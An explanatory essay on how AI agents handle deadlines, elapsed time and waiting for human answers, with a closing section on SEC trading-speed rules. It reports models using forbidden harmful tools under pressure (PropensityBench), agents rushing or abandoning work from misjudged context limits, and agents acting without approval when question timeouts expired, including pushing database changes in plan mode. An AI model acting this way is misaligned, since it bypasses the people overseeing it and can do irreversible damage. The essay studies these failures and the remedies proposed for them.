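The researchers then replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages in total. The same model now closed 98 to 100% of deals, and the only failures were pairs in which one side chose to walk away. Pairs with a time limit and no countdown had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were nearly always enough for a deal under the message limit, but they kept bargaining until time ran out.

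### A missing clock or an unused rule

These models had no clock, but they knew the time limit and the speaking rule and could see every message so far, which was most of what they needed to estimate the time. For example, if the two sides had exchanged 500 words, at least 200 seconds had passed. The control condition therefore tests both whether a model uses a stated rule and whether it has a sense of time.

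Two follow-up tests help separate these. In one, the researchers repeated the original time limit on every turn. In the other, they told the models to estimate the number of words exchanged, divide by 2.5, and subtract the result from the limit before deciding what to do. They ran new controls alongside each test because results for the same model had shifted over the months.

| Model | Added help | Deals without it | Deals with it | Deals with a countdown instead |
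|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 chat | Limit repeated | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | Limit repeated | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to calculate | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 chat | Told to calculate | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to calculate | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Repeating the time limit helped two models slightly and the third not at all, so forgetting the limit explains little. Telling GPT-5.1 chat to calculate the time helped it more than giving it a countdown. The model could estimate the time and act on its estimate, but did so only when told to. For GPT-4.1, the calculation helped about half as much as a countdown. It didn't help GPT-5 mini, and when the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the limit, the instruction cut that model's success rate from 95–98% to 21–60%.

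In a third test, each message came with the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency". GPT-5.1 chat closed more deals with this cue than with the exact countdown, even though the cue didn't include the time remaining. Knowing the time was evidently not enough, because the model also had to become readier to accept an offer as time ran short. But the cue was the same on every turn, even early on, when the deadline was still minutes away. An agent that hurries from the start isn't tracking the deadline, and it might concede too much to a patient opponent.

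The length of the messages also suggests that the models had a rule they didn't use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, wrote about 200 words per message, which took 80 seconds to "speak". Its pairs exchanged about three messages each and closed none of their 600 deals. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that it negotiates poorly, which may be true, but anyone would struggle to settle seven points in three messages. It could have written shorter messages, but even with a countdown they shrank by only 4%, and those of GPT-5.1 chat by 6%.

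Private reasoning also used up time. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message, so its pairs exchanged only two or three messages and rarely agreed.

GPT-5.1 chat's main problem, then, was failing to use the knowledge it had. That conclusion doesn't extend to every model, since the countdown clearly helped in only five of the ten model set-ups tested. In a second, harder negotiation, it raised success from 0% to at most 5%. The speaking charge doesn't explain the effect, because without it, the deal rate under a 30-second limit was still 1% in the control condition and 84% with a countdown. The experiments included no human comparison, although earlier research shows that people make more concessions and reach more agreements as a deadline approaches. All the models date from 2025.

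### Timestamps and stale information

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting a timestamp on every message helps only a little when models don't work out the time for themselves. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The agent can answer from the earlier result or look again. It should recheck a share price after a few minutes, but not the radius of the Earth.

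Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 on which the judges were confident. They scored a model by

½ × (share of stale cases where it looked again + share of fresh cases where it did not)

An agent that always looks again scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none of them scored above 65%.

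Most models reacted to timestamps by looking things up more often, whether or not the information was stale. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Models made a similar mistake with text length when Wang and colleagues asked them which of two answers had taken longer to write. Given token counts and timestamps showing that the shorter answer had taken longer, two small models were right only 13% and 16% of the time, while two models trained to reason were right at least 94% of the time.

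Reasoning didn't help much in TicToc, where nobody asked about time directly. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on the human judgements greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried, so the weakness doesn't seem to be built into language models.

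Some newer models notice the date but then ignore it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a conversation about an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. A month or more after the appointment, the user returned and asked how to plan the evening. Four models that showed their reasoning nearly always checked the clock when the question didn't include the date. Their reasoning noted that the appointment had passed in 342 of 346 replies, but 116 of those 342 still told the user to get ready for it.

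The error disappeared when the researchers stated that the appointment date had passed. It also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 58 of 87 replies, and the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. The test conversations were invented, in Chinese, and each about a single appointment, so an agent with a busy calendar might do worse. Still, the result suggests that a harness should tell the model that a date has passed, as well as giving the date.

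### A deadline measured in tokens

GPT-5.1 handled a limit counted in messages almost perfectly, so perhaps models only need deadlines in their own units. The context window is one test of this, because a long job can fill it, and the harness then usually has to replace the earlier text with a summary.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model neared what it took to be the end of that window, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and gave these wrong estimates as precise figures. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model felt anything.

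Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behavior, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also switched on a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. This worked well, because the model stayed far from its apparent deadline and behaved as though it had plenty of room.

A deadline in tokens can be as hard for a model to track as one in seconds. A model can easily count five messages but not 140,000 tokens, and it often doesn't know how many more tokens a job will need. So the unit alone doesn't explain why the message limit worked.

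*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit in six models that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. Even the hardest version, which took 4,095 moves, fitted within the models' limits, but models sometimes gave up, saying that the solution would be too long. Giving up in this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Giving up on a long puzzle and rushing a long coding job may therefore be separate problems.

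When the researchers asked models afterwards how many tokens an answer had taken, those that had expressed worry that the task was too long guessed about 24% too high, while the others guessed 19% too low. The researchers think that overestimates cause models to give up. This is hard to establish because the models gave their estimates after expressing the worry, and a model that has just called a task too long may choose a high number to match. Training a model on successful solutions that contained no such worries cut the behaviour by more than half.

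Later models still differ in how they handle the limit. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to summarise their own history. With a window of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer at the first warning that space was running out, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarised and carried on. The warning was accurate, so Opus hadn't misjudged the space as Sonnet 4.5 had, but it finished because of a limit it could have extended by summarising.

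Some of the models also summarised much too early. When Devoto and colleagues told Kimi to consider summarising only once the window was 85% full, it started at about 84% of a 128,000-token window. Without that instruction, it started at 29% and Opus at 16%. In windows of this size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 percentage points lower without the instruction than when the harness decided when to summarise, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no similar loss. The habit may come from training, since Kimi's developers penalised it for running too long, which teaches a model to save tokens whether or not they are scarce.

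### Breaking rules under pressure

Shortcuts in a coding job lower the quality of the work, but an agent in a hurry might also break safety rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions explained the harm that the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by using the forbidden one.

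The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. The six kinds of pressure included money, scarce resources and time. In the time version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and automated notices gave way to messages from senior executives.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool without pressure | Used it by the highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
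| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% |

The figures are averages across all six kinds of pressure, so they don't measure the effect of deadlines alone. Sehwag and colleagues report that each kind, including deadlines, raised the use of forbidden tools. When asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden in over 99% of cases. They could state the relevant fact and still act against it, as with the expired appointments.

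Part of the increase may come from repetition. A model under pressure got up to 13 rounds in which to use the forbidden tool, while the figure without pressure covers only the first. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using it in every round, whatever the messages said, it would do so at some point in

1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 ≈ 47%

of cases, almost exactly the observed rate. This assumes that the rounds are independent, which they probably aren't. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, only half its observed rate, so repetition can't explain everything. Models also often used the forbidden tool straight after a pressure message. A better test would compare these runs with equally long ones in which the messages applied no pressure.

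*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes how pressure can arise without a person applying it, when an agent works out that it can't finish a task within its limits, for instance before a deadline. If so, an agent that misjudges its limits could come under pressure from a deadline that doesn't exist. Cognition reported only shortcuts and unfinished work, not broken safety rules, but the two may be related.

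More recent models can follow rules under pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed agents to make a change that required a valid verification code. In 960 conversations each, two GPT-6 models never made the change without a valid code, and they still carried out at least 98% of the requests that had one. The much smaller Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed to have authority. The pressure came from insistent users rather than deadlines, and refusing was an acceptable way to end the conversation, whereas in PropensityBench an agent that obeyed the rule could never finish its job. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the same models would behave with a failing tool and ten minutes until a deadline.

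### Which clock a deadline should follow

Deadlines let people plan around each other without constant contact. If a company wants an answer by Friday, it can keep the job open until then and call the next candidate on Monday. The first candidate can tell another employer when she will decide. This works only if everyone means the same Friday. The test used earlier for prison sentences measures a duration by the process it serves, so by that test such a deadline should be measured in wall-clock time.

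If an agent at k = 1,000 rescaled a one-week deadline, the offer would expire after ten minutes, which is too little time for the candidate. If the agent keeps the calendar week, the harder task is not changing the agreed date after it has made up its mind.

Even in the four-minute negotiation, such an agent would have nearly three subjective days to think, but the two sides could still exchange only 600 spoken words. Private reasoning, which used up much of GPT-5's time, would take the faster agent almost no time, while talking would take as long as before. A fast negotiator should therefore work out in advance which offers it would accept, and keep its messages short.

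Unlike deadlines, token limits exist to control cost and memory, so it makes sense to measure them in the agent's own unit. An agent whose context window is full should write a summary and continue, rather than hand over half-finished work to someone who doesn't need it until next week.

The harness can report the two kinds of limit separately and convert the shared deadline into something the agent can act on, such as the number of messages it still has time to send. GPT-5.1 chat's messages took about 37 seconds each to speak, so "137 seconds left" meant time for three more. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test a countdown in messages, but it's worth trying because their model performed almost perfectly with message limits. The harness would have to recalculate the number from the wall clock every turn, because a long message from either side leaves time for fewer replies.

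## Waiting for a human answer: the sixty-second timeout in Claude Code

Deadlines can apply to humans too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that lets it ask the user a multiple-choice question in the middle of a job. It used to wait for the answer as long as necessary. In July 2026, users found that, from version 2.1.198, it waited 60 seconds, then chose an option itself and carried on.

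Anthropic had left this out of its changelog, so users had to work out what was happening. Within days the company reversed course, announcing in the notes for version 2.1.200 that Claude Code would no longer continue without an answer unless the user switched the timeout on. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, listed the new choices on 5 July as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never, which is the default. When the time runs out, the program takes whichever answer is selected at that moment, even if nobody chose it.

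A developer's blog post, *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), describes meeting the timeout on 9 July, presumably in an older version. The agent asked which approach to take, and while the developer was thinking, it picked an answer and started the work. This happened three times before the developer looked for the cause. They wrote that they had spent longer than 60 seconds picking a lunch order.

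### Why Anthropic added the timeout and why users objected

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that he had added the timeout because users told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologised for how he had released it, and said it should have been optional and listed in the changelog. He said he hadn't really intended the question tool as a safety gate, but realised that some users had come to treat it as one.

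The problem he was trying to solve is real. The critic whose article started the discussion replied that he, too, had left Claude with what he hoped was hours of work, and had come back to find that it had stopped near the start to ask a question.

But many users were at their desks when the minute ran out. One was looking up the answer in documentation on a second monitor, and the agent had moved on by the time they turned back. Another had built stops for human decisions into their work. A third pointed out that the question was also a last defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

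Some users defended the timeout because it didn't affect permissions. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes pauses for tool approval from pauses for Claude's questions, and the timeout applied only to questions. Another commenter argued that people who rely on Claude's decision to ask are poorly protected anyway, and should set external limits on what it can do. That is good security advice, but it doesn't help much with a question like whether to keep old customer records, where every option uses only tools the agent already has permission to use.

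The most useful comment was that the tool handles requests for authorisation, requests for missing information and questions of preference, and that these shouldn't share one timeout. A user who ignores a question about the colour of a button probably doesn't mind which colour the agent picks, but the agent shouldn't treat silence as permission to delete records.

### The same argument at Cursor and OpenAI

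Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had been complaining about timeouts since at least February. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported leaving some questions unanswered in Plan mode, where the agent is only supposed to plan. The agent built the plan anyway and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and recommended answering before the timeout.

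The user who started *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* sometimes got ten questions at once, ran out of time and lost the answers already written. Cursor's staff replied that users couldn't change the timeout and that the company had chosen it as the best default for most of them. They also confirmed that the harness reported a timeout to the model as a skip. A suspended model's only information about a wait is the text it receives afterwards, and that text was the same whether the user didn't care or was still typing. Another user suggested a separate message, such as "prompt timed out; user did not respond".

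In June, Cursor's staff wrote in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a* that recent versions no longer skipped questions. The user tested this by leaving the panel alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without confirming it. All three questions timed out. The staff later told skizadi_yahoo, in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, that continuing past an open question was a bug. Their fix kept the connection alive during the wait and restored the question if the connection dropped. By August, according to *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, the agent paused until the user answered or chose to skip. The user who started that thread thought the program had frozen, so an agent that waits also has to show clearly that it is waiting.

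OpenAI's Codex also had a 60-second timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from the software company Aident, traces it to an optional time limit that the model can attach to a question. Once the limit passes, the program may answer for the user, so the model partly controlled how long a person had to think. Some users stopped the countdowns by telling the model never to set a limit, but others still saw them. On 31 July, a request for an off switch was still open.

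Codex has since begun to let the agent keep working while a question is open. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes test versions from September in which the user sees a count of open questions and can answer or skip each one when convenient. A new question shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the user opens the question or starts typing. This is a clear improvement on timers that ran out while the user was mid-sentence. However, the design still depends on somebody seeing the question. OpenAI also had to update its instructions to GPT-6 Astra so that the model would ask this way only in sessions that have the tool for it.

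### How speed makes questions expensive

Suppose a job takes W hours of work at human speed, and the agent stops n times for an answer that takes a hours. For an agent that works k times faster than a human,

total time = W/k + n × a

Speed shrinks the first term but leaves the second alone. With 40 hours of work and 20 questions that each take ten minutes to answer, the results are:

| Speed (k) | Working | Waiting for answers | Share spent waiting | Total if every question times out after 60 seconds |
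|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 3 h 20 min | 8% | 40 h 20 min |
| 50 | 48 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 81% | 1 h 8 min |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 99% | 22 minutes |

At human speed, the agent works for two hours between questions, so a ten-minute wait for an answer hardly matters. At k = 1,000, it works for seven seconds between questions. Ending the wait after 60 seconds would save the human-speed agent 7% of its total time and the fastest agent 89%. The temptation to stop waiting therefore grows with speed, even though the questions are just as important.

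The formula overstates the problem for today's coding agents, because compiling and testing don't speed up. If they take 10 of the 40 hours, an agent with k = 50 spends 24% of its time waiting for people instead of 81%. But ten minutes is too low an estimate for a user who has gone home. One question asked at 6 p.m. and answered at 9 a.m. adds 15 hours, which is more than the rest of the job takes.

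Speed also changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose an answer takes ten minutes to arrive, the agent has a one in four chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess wastes work that would take a human four hours. At human speed (k = 1), guessing wastes an hour on average, so the question is worth the wait. At k = 6, guessing wastes ten minutes on average, the same as waiting for the answer. At k = 1,000, it wastes 3.6 seconds, and the agent might as well guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong.

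This is the best argument for a timeout, and it is a good one when the only consequence of a wrong guess is having to redo the work. But a deleted database or an email to the wrong customer does as much damage at k = 1,000 as at k = 1. A person working at human speed also has to notice that the guess was wrong.

### Who pays for the wait

The owner of the job loses the 3 hours and 20 minutes whatever kind of agent does the work. Thariq wanted to reduce that loss. Claude itself lost no time, because the model does no thinking between its question and the answer. The timer was part of the harness, and the person who added it was responding to user complaints, so the incident isn't evidence that language models are impatient.

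A brain-like AGI that kept running would also go through the wait. At k = 1,000, 60 seconds is about 17 hours of its thinking. Waiting for the 20 ten-minute answers would take 139 subjective days, in a job that contains 40 hours of work.

Nobody has built such an agent, so we can only guess how willing it would be to wait. If people approved 95 of its last 100 requests, the purpose of asking is to catch requests like the other five, but a fast learner might decide from the same record that waiting wastes time. The agent may also learn which questions get quick answers. Those will tend to be short ones with an obvious "yes", which are the least useful for oversight.

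Waiting could also make the approval out of date. An agent that waits a week for an answer will probably keep improving its plan, so the "yes" may apply to a version it has dropped. The designers would have to make the agent either leave the plan unchanged while it waits or ask again, which means waiting another week.

The simplest remedy is to suspend the brain-like agent from the moment it asks until the answer comes, as already happens with the language model. The owner loses nothing if the agent had no other work to do. As with emulations, this doesn't work for an agent that has to stay alert in the meantime, for instance to watch over a power station.

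Developers also train language models with rewards, so these models could acquire a similar reluctance to ask, though waiting itself wouldn't cause it. If nobody answers questions during training, or if the scoring penalises long runs, a model may learn that asking doesn't improve its score.

### Why the time to answer cannot shrink

By the test from the prison example, the time to answer has to stay at human scale however fast the agent becomes, because approval exists so that a human can think about what the agent is going to do. Even if the agent's speed makes ten minutes too long, shortening them in proportion would leave 0.6 seconds at k = 1,000, which is too short to read the question.

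The timer in Claude Code was rightly anchored to the wall clock, so it lasted 60 seconds whatever the model's speed. But 60 seconds was too short for a person to answer. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 100-word question takes 25 seconds to read, which leaves 35 seconds to think about it, look anything up and choose.

The time people take to answer also limits how much time a faster agent can save. Even an infinitely fast agent would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for the job in the table, so it would finish only 13 times faster than an agent at human speed. To shorten the job further, the owner has to reduce the number of questions or let something other than a human answer them.

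OpenAI has done both. Codex runs most of its actions in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes can do only limited damage. In Auto-review mode, an automatic reviewer judges requests to act outside it. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. After 4 of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask. If each answer took ten minutes, the total wait would be 120 hours for 720 interruptions and half an hour for 3.

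This is the only arrangement here in which the time to answer shrinks as agents get faster, because the reviewer is also a machine. But the owner gives up the human thinking that approval was meant to provide. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped, and OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on use. In the discussion of the Claude Code timeout, one commenter warned about Claude Code's similar automatic mode, in which a classifier checks requests. The classifier can be wrong, and text that misleads the agent may also mislead the classifier. Others had found automatic review good at judging what they had implicitly allowed.

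### Ways to wait less

Much of the ten minutes isn't thinking time. Suppose the user takes seven minutes to notice a question and three to answer it. Only the three minutes need protecting, and the agent can save some of the seven by asking several questions together. If b is the time to notice, c the time to answer, and the agent puts its n questions in g groups,

total time = W/k + g × b + n × c

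The 20 questions take 88 minutes instead of 200 when they are asked in four groups of five. At k = 50, this cuts the whole job from a little over four hours to about two and a quarter. But any timer has to be longer for larger groups. Cursor's users ran out of time partly because ten questions arrived together and each needed some research.

Asking early also helps because the user is still there. Superpowers, a popular plugin for Claude Code, begins a project with a series of questions about what the product should do. One user in the Hacker News discussion instead tells Claude their own plans, for instance that they are going to make dinner and it should work for the next two hours. Neither habit deals with problems that appear only halfway through the job.

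For those, the agent can work on something else. According to Cursor's release notes, *Subagents, Skills, and Image Generation*, its agent can keep reading files, making edits or running commands while a question is open, then use the answer as soon as it arrives. Reading files is usually harmless, but edits and commands are safe only if the user can undo them. One commenter pointed out that Claude Code didn't save a version of the project before carrying on, so it might overwrite work that existed nowhere else. Another had once rebuilt a lost project from the chat history. Neither a saved version nor a chat history helps if the agent has changed a live server.

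Another difficulty is that a very fast agent can do a lot of work based on a guess. A user who returns after ten minutes at k = 1,000 finds a week's worth of work, and may accept a choice they would have rejected at the start. The agent's speed can also help solve this problem, at least when the work costs little to run and is easy to undo. If the question has three possible answers and each leads to four hours of human-speed work, the agent can build all three versions in 43 seconds. The user can then choose between finished results, which is often easier than choosing between descriptions.

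Another way to avoid a wait is to treat silence as a refusal. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting to Claude Code that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission, and the agent continues its turn without it. Codex users can also have some categories of approval request rejected automatically, according to OpenAI's documentation. This removes the wait as thoroughly as a timeout does. When it goes wrong, the user finds a task unfinished, which is usually better than finding that the agent has done something they didn't want.

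Refusal has its own risk, because an agent that can't use one method may look for another. In PropensityBench, models whose safe tool kept failing often turned to a forbidden one. So blocking a particular command isn't enough, and the agent also needs to know what the user didn't allow and that it's acceptable to report the job as unfinished.

The three kinds of question in the Hacker News comment seem to call for different treatment when nobody answers:

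| What the agent needs | What it should do if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Permission for something hard to undo | Treat silence as a "no" and do other work, or stop |
| Information that only the user has | Leave the question open and do work that doesn't depend on it |
| A preference between workable options | Choose one, keep it easy to reverse and tell the user |

Mercer recommends instructions along these lines for Codex. If the user is away and the agent faces a choice about read-only research, it may take the narrowest option. It must stop before writing files, sending messages, buying or deleting anything, changing permissions or expanding the task.

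### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should think and behave, takes a similar approach. It acknowledges that stopping for human input during long autonomous tasks can take a lot of time, and says Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and working productively in the meantime. But Claude should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the time. The constitution also says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight.

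The constitution guides the model but not the harness, the program around it. In the July incident, Claude asked a question, as the constitution recommends, and the harness then supplied an answer that the user had never given. Training a model to ask, however carefully, achieves little if another part of the system can answer for the human. Anthropic dealt with a related loophole on 9 November, when it made Claude Code reject answers from certain host programs if they set a hidden timeout field on a question.

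OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, relies more on agreement in advance. Under its 2025 version, an agent doing extended work should have an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause for confirmation. The scope also includes a time limit, after which the agent must stop unless a human agrees to a new one. If no human responds, the agent therefore stops, whereas Claude Code's timeout allowed it to continue.

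A time limit of this kind still becomes looser as agents get faster, because they do more in each hour. The limit is meant to stop an agent from getting too far before a human looks at what it has done, so it should count work as well as hours. Claude's desktop app already does this on a small scale by limiting how many messages a coding session can send to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20 in November. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't send more messages than a slow one before waiting.

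## A stock-market rule that had to redefine "immediately"

The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had to adapt human rules to machine speed years before AI companies did. Its rules protect share prices at which an order can trade "immediately", a word it adopted in 2005, when some trading floors took 15 seconds to answer an order. By 2016, trading programs made decisions in microseconds (millionths of a second), and a trading venue called IEX applied to become an exchange with a deliberate delay of 350 microseconds. The SEC had to decide whether trading still counted as immediate with a delay hundreds of times shorter than a blink.

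### What the word was for

Shares in one company trade on many exchanges. If one exchange offers a share at $10.00, Rule 611 generally stops the others from selling it to a customer at $10.01. The rule covers only automated quotations, which an exchange must honour "immediately and automatically". Under an older system without that condition, an order could wait for a slow trading floor and miss both the floor's price and the slightly worse prices available elsewhere.

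The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) recounts how the agency first defined "immediate." In 2005 firms suggested limits between 250 milliseconds and one second, but the SEC declined to set a number and instead ruled out any "intentional device" that delayed the response. Accidental delays were acceptable, and other markets could ignore an exchange for slowness only if it repeatedly took more than a second. An overloaded exchange that took 900 milliseconds could therefore count as immediate, while IEX's deliberate delay of 0.35 milliseconds disqualified it.

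### A coil of fibre

IEX's delay came from about 38 miles of optical fibre coiled in a box. Orders to IEX's computers and the replies both had to pass through it. Reuters' *SEC Approves New National Stock Exchange To Rival NYSE, Nasdaq* (2016) noted that no other US exchange would have such a "speed bump".

The coil mainly protected pegged orders, whose prices the exchange keeps adjusting to match the wider market. Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order to sell at $10.01, halfway between the best bid of $10.00 and the best offer of $10.02. The best bid then jumps to $10.04 and the best offer to $10.06. IEX needs, say, 200 microseconds to detect the change and raise the fund's price to $10.05. Without the coil, a trader who sees the jump first and reaches IEX within 100 microseconds can buy at $10.01 and sell elsewhere at $10.04. The coil makes the trader's order take 450 microseconds,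 so it arrives after IEX has raised the fund's price.

IEX's own price updates didn't go through the coil. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*, IEX wanted to prevent anyone from trading there on a price change before IEX knew about it. The approval order, as quoted by the brokerage firm Themis Trading, accepted that the coil helped to protect pegged orders from trades at "stale" prices. The coil let IEX respond to a price change before its fastest customers could, but it didn't help slow traders catch up with fast ones, because it delayed everyone equally.

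### Why rivals objected and how the SEC answered

Lawyers for Nasdaq, a rival exchange, cited dictionaries that define "immediate" as "occurring without delay". The SEC replied that nobody can reach a quotation instantaneously and that even the 2005 rule allowed for some delay.

The trading firm Hudson River Trading argued that a millisecond is negligible only "from the perspective of a human trader". In large stocks, more than a fifth of displayed orders were executed or cancelled within a millisecond of appearing, so the price might be gone by the time a delayed order arrived. A traders' association warned of a "hall of mirrors" in which nobody could tell real prices from old ones.

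The SEC's best argument was that distance already caused longer delays. A trader with computers beside the big New Jersey exchanges needed three to four milliseconds to reach the Chicago Stock Exchange, whose prices were protected. It would be unfair to protect those prices but not the prices of a New Jersey exchange with a much shorter delay. This answers the claim that the delay would make IEX's prices unusable, but it doesn't show that the delay was harmless. The SEC accepted that the fastest traders might notice it and that some of their strategies might work slightly less well.

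| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq's system handling an order | 40 microseconds |
| IEX's coil, one way | 350 microseconds |
| IEX's coil, there and back | 700 microseconds |
| New Jersey to the Chicago Stock Exchange | 3–4 milliseconds |
| Shortest limit suggested in 2005 | 250 milliseconds |
| Slow response that let other markets ignore an exchange | over 1 second |
| Response from a trading floor in 2005 | up to 15 seconds |

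Citadel (2016), another large trading firm, objected to making such a significant change by reinterpreting the rule. It also feared manipulation, because someone could place misleading orders on a delayed exchange less than a millisecond before the market close, when nobody else could reach them in time. The SEC thought this would be hard in practice, because the orders would have to arrive within a few microseconds of the right moment.

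Nasdaq also warned that any fixed threshold would go out of date as technology improved. The SEC had proposed to treat delays under a millisecond as acceptable, but it left that number out of the final interpretation. A deliberate delay now counts as immediate if it is *de minimis*, meaning too short to impair "fair and efficient access" to an exchange's prices. According to Markets Media, separate staff guidance treats delays of less than one millisecond as de minimis, which covers IEX's 700-microsecond delay.

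An exchange that wants a delay must still publish it as a rule and get it through the SEC's review. The agency said it would be concerned about delays that applied only to some traders, or that traders could pay to avoid.

The SEC compared the delay from IEX's coil with how long signals take to travel between exchanges, not with how fast programs decide. Nasdaq's system could handle 17 orders, one after another, in the time a message took to pass through the coil both ways. Faster chips won't shorten the travel time between exchanges much, because signals can't travel faster than light. "Immediately" is therefore tied to wall-clock time at the scale of a computer network instead of a trading floor, which isn't quite the same as rescaling the word to machine speed.

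### Whether the rule still stands

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, along with the definition that contains "immediately". The SEC argues in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) that the rule has outlived its purpose. It dates from a time when the links between exchanges could allow a market 30 seconds to respond, but fast connections are now widely available. The SEC also thinks the rule contributed to an "arms race" for speed. The rule protected the prices of even tiny exchanges, which encouraged new ones to open, and fast traders could exploit the small differences between their prices. The number of exchanges has grown from eight when the SEC adopted the rule to 17 now.

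The rule was still in force in October, when Gayed (2026) reported in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior SEC official expected it to end in the first quarter of 2027. Lyudvig (2026) also wrote in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that changes would probably come in early 2027.

If the rule is repealed, brokers will still have to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers. Speed is one factor they must consider, but that duty sets no time limit.

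Parts of Rule 611 still use a one-second window, which is long for a trading program. One exception allows a trade at a worse price if that price would have been acceptable at any point in the previous second. The SEC added it in 2005 because prices could change faster than markets could respond. A program that reacts in 10 microseconds could react 100,000 times in that second. In 2016 the SEC said its one-second standards might need review, but it didn't change them.

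### Why a halt still lasts 15 minutes

The same market also has pauses on a human timescale. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% fall triggers a halt. In March 2020, 7% falls halted trading on four days.

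Regulators introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987, and they originally lasted one or two hours. If they had shrunk as much as exchange response times, which fell from 15 seconds on a trading floor to 700 microseconds at IEX, a one-hour halt would now last about a sixth of a second. Halts have become shorter, perhaps partly because news and money move faster, but they are still long enough for a phone call.

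The difference follows from each rule's purpose, the test applied earlier to prison sentences. "Immediately" is there so that an order can reach a price before it disappears, and computers do all of that work. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened, check for mistakes and decide whether they still want to sell. It has to be long enough for them to think, as does the time allowed for answering an agent's request for approval.

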